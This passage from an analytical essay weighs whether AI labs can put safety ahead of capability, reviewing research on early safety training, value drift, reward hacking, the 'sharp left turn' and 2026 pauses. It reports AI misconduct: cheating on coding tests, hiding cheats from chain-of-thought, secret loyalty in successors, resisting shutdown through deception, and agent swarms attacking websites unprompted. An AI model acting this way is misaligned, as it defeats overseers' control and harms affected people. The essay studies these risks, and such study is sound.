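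The best time to start the lessons changed to 0% when the researchers used the warning tag to steer the model's output, perhaps because the model then had longer to learn what the tag meant. In this method, called safety-aware decoding, a program keeps ten possible continuations of the text and discards the half that the model rates as most likely to lead to the tag. Even with this method, models that started the lessons at 20% or 60% were better at resisting attacks that a computer had optimised against them.

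Early lessons didn't seem to make the models less capable. Models whose lessons started at 0%, 20% and 60% of training averaged 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6% on seven capability tests, while the control averaged 36.1%. The differences are small, and more than half of the gap between the 0% and 60% starts comes from a single trivia test.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow rules if safety lessons come before it has a good grasp of language, while later lessons can build on concepts it already has. They haven't tested this explanation. Models that started the lessons earlier also received more of them in total, although safety didn't rise steadily with the amount.

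This is some evidence for teaching safety early, but not for teaching it before everything else. It covers refusals and harmful completions, not goals, and a model could refuse every request for a weapon recipe and still have a hidden goal. The later training was also only a single round of school mathematics, which is much milder than the training that turns a language model into an AI researcher.

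### What a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring goals in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a model trained on text about dangerous AIs learns to expect an AI, including itself, to behave dangerously. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the text about AI.

They then asked the model 4,174 questions about difficult situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals while it appears to follow the developers'. The model had to choose between these.

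For the questions based on articles, the researchers had other AI models write thousands of documents per question, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, about AIs in similar situations. These made up about 1% of the training text. They wrote none for the questions based on textbooks, which therefore test whether a lesson carries over to new cases. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, before any chat training:

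| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual text plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| The usual text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, while a model trained on very little text about AI may never have seen an example of that choice.

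The difference also survived later training. All the models went through the same chat training, with 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the usual text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model that had read stories of well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The harm from extra stories of misaligned AIs did not last, though. After chat training, the model that had read them behaved better than the one that had read only the usual text, perhaps because familiarity with bad behavior made that behavior easier to train away.

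In a comparison of different timings, a model that read the good stories throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after chat training. A model that read about a tenth as many, only in a short final stage of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. If late lessons work nearly as well as early ones, a laboratory could raise capability first and add the lessons afterwards, which undermines one reason for putting safety first.

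The best reply comes from premise 1. A capable model that has already acquired its own goal might only pretend to accept what it is taught late in training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a good starting point could make a model less likely to acquire such a goal, but their models were too weak to test this. If they are right, the proposed order of training matters most for the models that are hardest to experiment on safely.

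The experiment has other limits. A model's choice between two written options may show what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, not what the model itself would do when acting on its own for hours. The later training also left out the reinforcement learning that companies use to improve reasoning. Models trained on the good stories scored slightly lower on capability tests, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

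### When later training leaves values alone

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values through the stages of training after pretraining. They define a model's "values" as the positions it takes on questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

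Fine-tuning on conversations set the models' positions quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. A different collection made the same model more supportive of immigration. Both collections had mainly been used to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was a side effect.

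The next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, changed these positions very little. This is only weak evidence that they persist, because the training data contained almost nothing that would push the models' values in any direction. The paired replies in the standard datasets differed mostly in style and hardly ever in values.

To test the effect of more pressure, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The result depended on the training method. With direct preference optimization, a common method for training on such pairs, the Llama model's support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred replies supported it. When the preferred replies opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because the method makes it harder for the model to move away from its starting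 point. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, produced almost no change in either case because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

Developers can partly choose how much of an earlier lesson survives. A stronger penalty preserves more of it, but also preserves any earlier mistakes and may slow the learning of new skills. It may also affect transparency. In a few training runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models trained with a stronger penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, though there were too few runs to be confident that the penalty was the cause.

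There is similar evidence from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and fine-tuning on examples. The two versions of each model had very similar results on tests of misaligned choices, cheating and unsafe replies, so later reinforcement learning apparently neither improved nor worsened these properties much. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

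If fine-tuning has such lasting effects, developers need to get it right, which is difficult. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that the obvious method, removing bad examples from the data, often works surprisingly poorly, so faults can evidently persist as well as good lessons. The traits studied included expressing negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

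### When a model learns to cheat

The most worrying evidence against premise 4 comes from models that learn to cheat on programming tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied such models in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning environments. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that discovered how to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, although they had been rewarded only for cheating at code.

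A cheat of this kind might make a program exit with a success signal before any test can fail. A model that learns to earn rewards this way may also learn something broader about what sort of AI it is. It would be as if a hospital praised the nurse for falsifying one form, and she then started stealing from patients.

Golechha and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models. In one version, the instructions described three cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to cheat under most settings. In another, the instructions didn't mention the cheats, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about them. Two of the four learned to cheat.

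The broader misbehavior was much less consistent. In the version with documents, the worst model gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time on average, largely because of a 65% rate on a test about framing a colleague. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain all of the increase. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model became less misaligned than before. Learning to cheat therefore seems to lead to broader misbehavior in some models, but it doesn't always do so.

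MacDiarmid and colleagues' remedy was "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, or even asking it to cheat. The idea is that a model following instructions has less reason to learn that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results with this method. In their test, the highest rates of misbehavior on two measures occurred with inoculation prompts.

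Early good lessons may not protect a model from later training that rewards bad behavior. Tice and colleagues found that their stories of well-behaved AIs didn't stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data. The stories' effect had survived ordinary chat training, so whether bad behavior is rewarded seems to matter more than how much later training there is. A laboratory that taught safety first and then trained its model on tasks with easy cheats could lose what it had gained. It would do better to fix the tasks, or at least check the model after each stage.

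Small losses could also add up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round kept 95% of what the previous one had, a model would have only about 60% left after ten rounds. There is no sound measurement of the real figure. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims to track this kind of drift, but the model it tested seems to have revised its answers without any change to its weights. The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

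### The sharp left turn

In all these experiments, later training made at most a modest difference to how capable the models were. MIRI's Nate Soares thinks the real trouble comes with a much bigger jump in capability. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI becomes able to master subjects far beyond its training but the good behavior it learned earlier does not extend as far.

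1. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because the same facts and logic apply everywhere. Once an AI has learned enough of them, it can use them in fields it never trained on.
2. These lessons work for almost any goal, so learning them doesn't pull an AI towards the goal its developers want.
3. They also give it reasons to abandon some of its training. For example, an AI that understands its situation can see that it will achieve less of whatever it wants if people shut it down.
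4. So its abilities will carry over to the new situations, and its good behavior, by default, won't.

Soares compares this to human evolution. Hunger and sexual desire evolved because people who had them left more descendants. When people became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they kept acting on those desires rather than adopting the goal of spreading their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

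Soares also imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters switch it off, and trains it on moral dilemmas until it answers them well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable and starts to avoid being shut down, deceiving people when that helps. On this view, teaching an AI good behavior while it is weak gives its developers false confidence. Soares says such a jump in capability doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself, since humans pulled far ahead of other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

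The second step is the most important, and the analogy gives it only limited support. Natural selection couldn't foresee condoms or change its methods, whereas developers can look for a problem and adjust the training. Soares acknowledges this advantage but doesn't think current plans use it well enough.

Others argue the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that recognising a good result is often easier than achieving it. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can tell that a cure for malaria would be good, and an AI might similarly apply what it knows about people's wishes to technologies it can't yet build. But this argument works better for understanding values than for adopting them, and Soares is worried about adoption.

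*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy each side expects an AI to have. That seems right, because if people check an AI's work in every new field, they can correct its values there as well as its mistakes. An AI that learns by itself is corrected only by reality, which, as Bensinger argued, corrects beliefs but not preferences. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

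A more optimistic participant in the discussion of that review expected capability to grow fairly smoothly, so developers could learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the next one's training. Someone replied that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. The optimist did make an exception for recursive self-improvement, especially without people involved, because it could make progress much faster.

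The experiments provide a little evidence for each side. The stories of well-behaved AIs improved answers to questions the stories didn't cover, so lessons about behavior can carry over to new cases. The cheating results show that bad lessons can spread too, which doesn't fit the view that everything a model learns about behavior is a shallow habit. But Ji and colleagues found that rebound grew with model size, which fits Soares's expectation that good behavior becomes less secure as models improve. Their models reverted to what they had learned in pretraining, though, while Soares predicts that a capable AI will move towards goals of its own.

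None of this would change Soares's mind much. He wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't count as evidence against him, and that he expected weaker AIs to improve on measures of alignment before a sharp left turn. He admits it is inconvenient that people who doubt him may continue to do so until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him. So could an AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say exactly which.

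Finishing the safety work on a weak AI achieves little if Soares is right, because premise 4 then fails where the proposal most needs it. If the optimists are right, early lessons can last as long as developers keep checking them and increase capability in small steps. That favours the lead reading over the strict one. But the optimistic case is weakest for an AI that improves itself, so it depends on people staying involved in every round of training.

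## Whether developers can hold general capability back

If early lessons last best when developers raise capability in small steps and check the model after each one, developers need time for the checks, and Premise 5 is that they can get it. A laboratory could move AI labour from capability to safety, leave some of its chips idle, or try to agree with its rivals to slow down together. In 2026 the leading companies delayed some of their work by weeks, but nobody has held capability back for as long as the safety work might take.

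### Carlsmith's two loops

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that start once AI can do useful research. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable ones, which then help even more with building their successors. In the safety loop, AI systems help people align AI, measure its risks and control its development, which lets people safely use more capable systems for the same work. The safety loop has to keep up with the capability loop, or people have to restrain the capability loop until the safety loop catches up.

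Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems can contribute a great deal to safety but can't yet disempower people. An AI in the sweet spot might run hundreds of alignment experiments a week, but it couldn't escape from the laboratory and survive outside. The main objections are the ones that automated alignment research faces: people may misjudge the work, an AI with goals of its own may sabotage it, and an AI capable enough to help may already be too dangerous. His replies are much the same as those he gives for automated alignment research, but he adds that the danger depends on people's defences as well as on the AI, so better security and monitoring can make the sweet spot larger.

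Even if Carlsmith's replies are right, the sweet spot helps only if developers stay in it long enough and do the safety work while there. He recognises that they may have too little time or invest too little, so it is important to know how much labour would be enough.

### How large a share safety needs

In a toy model, a laboratory divides all its AI labour between safety and capability. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

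- *f* is the share of the labour that goes to safety, so 1 − *f* goes to capability.
- *a* is the capability the laboratory would gain in a month if all its labour went to capability.
- *b* is the safety it would gain in a month if all its labour went to safety.
- *s* is the spillover, the capability that comes as a side effect of each unit of safety.

One unit of safety is enough to deal with the extra danger from one unit of capability. In a month, safety grows by *bf*, and capability grows by *a*(1 − *f*) from the capability work plus *sbf* from spillover. Safety therefore gains on capability only if

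*bf* > *a*(1 − *f*) + *sbf*

which rearranges to

*f* > *a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *s*))

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 10, and the laboratory spends three weeks of every four on safety. Safety grows by 7.5. If the spillover is 0.5, capability grows by 6.25 (2.5 from direct work and 3.75 from spillover), which is less than safety. If the spillover is 0.75, capability grows by about 8.1, which is more than safety, even though safety gets three quarters of the labour.

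The share that safety has to exceed depends on the spillover and on how productive the two kinds of work are:

| Spillover | Both kinds of work equally productive | Capability work twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

A laboratory that gives safety a fifth of its labour needs *b*(1 − *s*) to be more than four times *a*. An hour of safety work would have to achieve more than four times as much as an hour of capability work if there were no spillover, and more than eight times as much with a spillover of 0.5.

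The separability of the safety work is 1 − *s*, so premise 5 becomes harder to satisfy as premise 3 weakens. Spillover also depends on what the labour is used for. Training agents to be better researchers probably produces far more spillover than using them to test a model for hidden goals.

The model assumes that twice as much labour gives twice as much progress. That assumption fails if people have to check the results. If a laboratory's reviewers can check only ten safety papers a week, agents that write thirty won't triple its safety progress, and the laboratory can help safety research catch up only by doing less capability work.

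The formula also assumes that later training doesn't undo any safety. If each unit of capability destroyed 0.2 units of safety, the lowest share in the table would rise from 50% to about 55%. The formula only shows whether safety is gaining on capability, so a laboratory whose safety starts far behind could be above the required share for years before it caught up.

Better AI doesn't change the required share if it speeds up both kinds of work equally. But if both become ten times as fast, a laboratory below that share falls behind ten times as fast.

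Rivals make it harder to keep safety ahead of capability. If two equally large laboratories share all their safety findings, and one gives safety 80% of its labour while the other gives it 10%, their combined share is 45%. Safety then falls behind even in the easiest case in the table. If they don't share their findings, the laboratory giving 10% falls even further behind on safety.

Finally, the model assumes that no labour is idle. Leaving labour idle could also let safety catch up, but even in the easiest case, a laboratory with a fifth of its labour on safety would have to leave more than three fifths of the total idle.

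### How fast capability research is speeding up

The best evidence about the speed of capability work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

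They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

The factor of two is very uncertain. The estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index may also exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

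In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The figures of 12 and two could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the company would work about twice as fast.

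This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic had already noticed the effect in June, when people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and weren't confident.

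Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that exactly what was driving the speedup was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it might show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, secrecy limits spillover from safety research, but it also leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement.

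The assessment also shows how hard it is to tell when a company has reached a limit. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When the possible error is so much larger than the distance to the threshold, a developer that wants to slow down in time has to act before it is sure it has reached the threshold.

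METR measured only capability. If capability work has become twice as productive and safety work hasn't, the share that safety needs rises from a half to two thirds without spillover, and from two thirds to 80% with a spillover of 0.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a difference of this kind. He thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring but is unlikely to speed them up as much as it could speed up pretraining, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

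### What the laboratories plan to do with AI labour

Of the leading developers discussed here, only OpenAI has published the share of its computing power it would give to safety. In July 2023 it promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Safety and capability work would have continued together, with most of the resources still going to capability. The team's share would also have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled three times, the same chips would have made up 2.5% of the total.

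OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Even a published share of computing power therefore gives little assurance unless somebody can check that the team receives it.

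OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person in its research organisation. They still needed a lot of direction, and people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

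OpenAI also says it is working to scale safety alongside capability, though it can't assume that safety will keep pace. It adds that an automated researcher could also do alignment research. It doesn't say what share of its agents' work goes to safety, but it could probably work this out, since it has already sorted their output by stage of research, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Sorting the same output by purpose would give an estimate of *f*, though some work serves both safety and capability.

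Anthropic leaves open whether value understanding and self-transparency will come before general capability. In June it described a future in which AI builds its own successors, and said that whether and how the alignment problem would be solved there was among the things it was least certain about. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Neither figure measures how much of that work is on safety.

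Claude is also starting to take over some of the decisions about what to do next. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments when a person had taken an unhelpful detour during an investigation, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude model acting as judge rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time. But where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. People who know when they are likely to be wrong could already benefit from asking a model for suggestions, but they can't yet leave the decisions to it.

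Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster at Meta want developers to keep people involved in AI research permanently. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they propose training AI specifically to collaborate with researchers at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors. This collaboration would include work on safety, which they want to start now instead of adding safety to finished systems. They also expect more capability to make some systems safer. For example, they think disguised harmful requests succeed because models don't understand that someone is tricking them.

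Weston and Foerster also propose developing safety and capability together, but don't say how much of the effort should go to each. They argue that co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, would reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI working alone, so it isn't a way to hold capability back. The safety claim is more convincing than the speed claim, since people who take part in every step have more chances to notice a fault. The speed claim may be true only while people contribute something that AI can't. Once AI can do every step, waiting for people slows the work down, and a company that values speed will want to remove them.

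None of these four plans puts safety first in the strict sense, and only the one that OpenAI abandoned gives a number.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Companies have made conditional promises to pause development. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

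The first real pauses followed an accident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service its models used for training, and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found early evidence that the model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on models of that class to more secure systems.

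According to OpenAI, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, but the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers had evidently moved most of the freed chips to other work. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips, and that the total in use fell by only about 2%.

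This is a serious problem for premise 5. A rule that restricts one model may slow work on that model, but the labour goes elsewhere, and much of it may still go to capability. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use computing power that comes under new controls. A laboratory that followed the proposal would decide in advance to use chips freed by a pause for safety work.

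In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its next generation, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that such a swarm could take over computers across the entire internet within six to 12 months.

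Amodei wanted to slow development rather than halt it, so that work on preventing risks could catch up. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that matter, and studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

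This supports the lead reading of the proposal more than the strict one. If he is right, a laboratory that stopped too early would use up its own and its investors' patience on models it could learn little from, but one that waited until faults were obvious might have very little time left.

Other executives publicly agreed with Amodei. Elon Musk, however, said that research itself was unlikely to slow in practice, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping a model private protects people from its misuse, but the company can still use it to build a better one. Peter Wildeford observed, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the acceleration at Anthropic is only visible when unreleased models are counted.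 Premise 5 therefore requires limits on how companies use their models internally.

Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards in place.

Anthropic went a little further in November. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing future ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

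The 14-day rule comes closest to what the proposal recommends, because it seems to let Anthropic use a new model for safety research before using it for capability research. It also resembles Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, except that it is measured in days instead of improvements.

At the current pace, the rule slows Anthropic's research very little. Suppose a new model arrives every six weeks and makes capability research 10% faster than the last one did. If the company has to use the old model for the first two weeks, its research over the six weeks is only about 3% slower. If each new model doubled the speed, the loss would be about 17%. If models could build their successors in a few days, the rule would delay the start of each one's work by two weeks, so it would limit a runaway process much more than ordinary progress. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines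 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could become longer over time.

The six-week delay is also small compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it would have to stop capability work for half of every year just to return to its old pace. The delay doesn't stop even six weeks of that work, since it affects only one stage of training and other capability research can continue. Still, it is some evidence that a company can choose to wait before something goes wrong, because unlike OpenAI's summer pauses, it wasn't a response to trouble.

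### A common limit

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that every leading developer promise not to train models beyond a certain level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

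This applies the lead reading to a whole industry, and self-transparency is the ability that has to come first. Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on how to test such models and how to challenge their safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such an agreement would give overseers a way to stop a model whose developer couldn't explain why it was safe, though somebody would have to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

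He proposed measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and said transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics had appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.7 and 0.68.

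If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. The next window begins at about 50%. The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that important abilities appeared at levels nobody had predicted. That is a good reason to set a limit before the next window, though it also means nobody can say which limit would be low enough.

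Perplexity also has practical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's figure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 30 for each. A model that divides the passage into 40 tokens averages 0.75 per token, but one that divides it into 50 averages 0.6. Developers could avoid this by using the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters.

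After pretraining, a company could use reinforcement learning and better tools to make an AI much more capable without improving its perplexity, and so stay within a perplexity limit. Pachocki mentions "other measurements", which would have to cover these gains. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thought that perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

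### Whether one company can slow down alone

The usual objection to holding capability back is that a careful company that slows down will lose to a careless one. Anthropic says a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who is in front. Governments make similar arguments about each other. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

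The objection is strong against a long halt by one company. A laboratory that is six months ahead can wait six months without being overtaken, but then it has no lead left if it needs to wait again at the next stage. The lead reading requires repeated delays, so one company can't follow it for long if its rivals keep going at full speed.

If every company slows down by the same amount, none of them falls behind the others. Amodei says that coordination would give developers time without them losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Whether such an agreement would hold depends on what each company would do if it thought the others were keeping to it.

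Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 and racing each other at 1, and a company that slows down while the other races gets 0. If the company that races alone gets 2, neither wants to break an agreement to slow down as long as it trusts the other to keep it. If it gets 4, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and only inspections and penalties can make them keep the agreement. These numbers are invented, but the second case fits Anthropic's statement that the incentive to break a pause quietly would be enormous.

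A pause in AI development would be harder to verify than a nuclear arms treaty. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the equipment it uses has many other purposes. Countries took decades to develop the methods and trust needed to verify earlier arms treaties. A pause would also need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

Amodei's first step was meant to help with this. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, as some banks do with government supervisors, so that the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's experience at Anthropic was similar. An evaluator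 with partial access could probably confirm that a large training run had stopped, but might not be able to tell whether the researchers were using the freed chips for safety.

Companies may also need a government's permission to agree on a pace. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally challenging without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) therefore outlines a law that would include embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on how fast the frontier advances. A law would bind companies that don't want to cooperate, but only in one country.

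Amodei's plan for rivals abroad relies on keeping a lead over them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, while also seeking agreement with China on safety. These aims partly conflict, because China has less reason to trust a proposal for a joint slowdown from a country that is trying to keep it behind. But a lead gives American companies some time even without an agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that competition with China is manageable.

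Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the risk that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. The answer matters for premise 5 because if rivals' refusal to stop is the only obstacle, better verification could remove it, but verification would make little difference if developers wouldn't want a long pause even with everyone included.

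The race objection is weaker against moving labour to safety than against stopping work. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time without teaching them anything. If it instead uses that labour to develop a better test for hidden goals and publishes it, its rivals can use the test too, so the whole field becomes somewhat safer even if the company loses ground. This favours the share reading for a company acting alone. However, the share it can spare may be well below the half or two thirds needed for safety in the toy model, and its rivals would also have to slow down to make up the difference.
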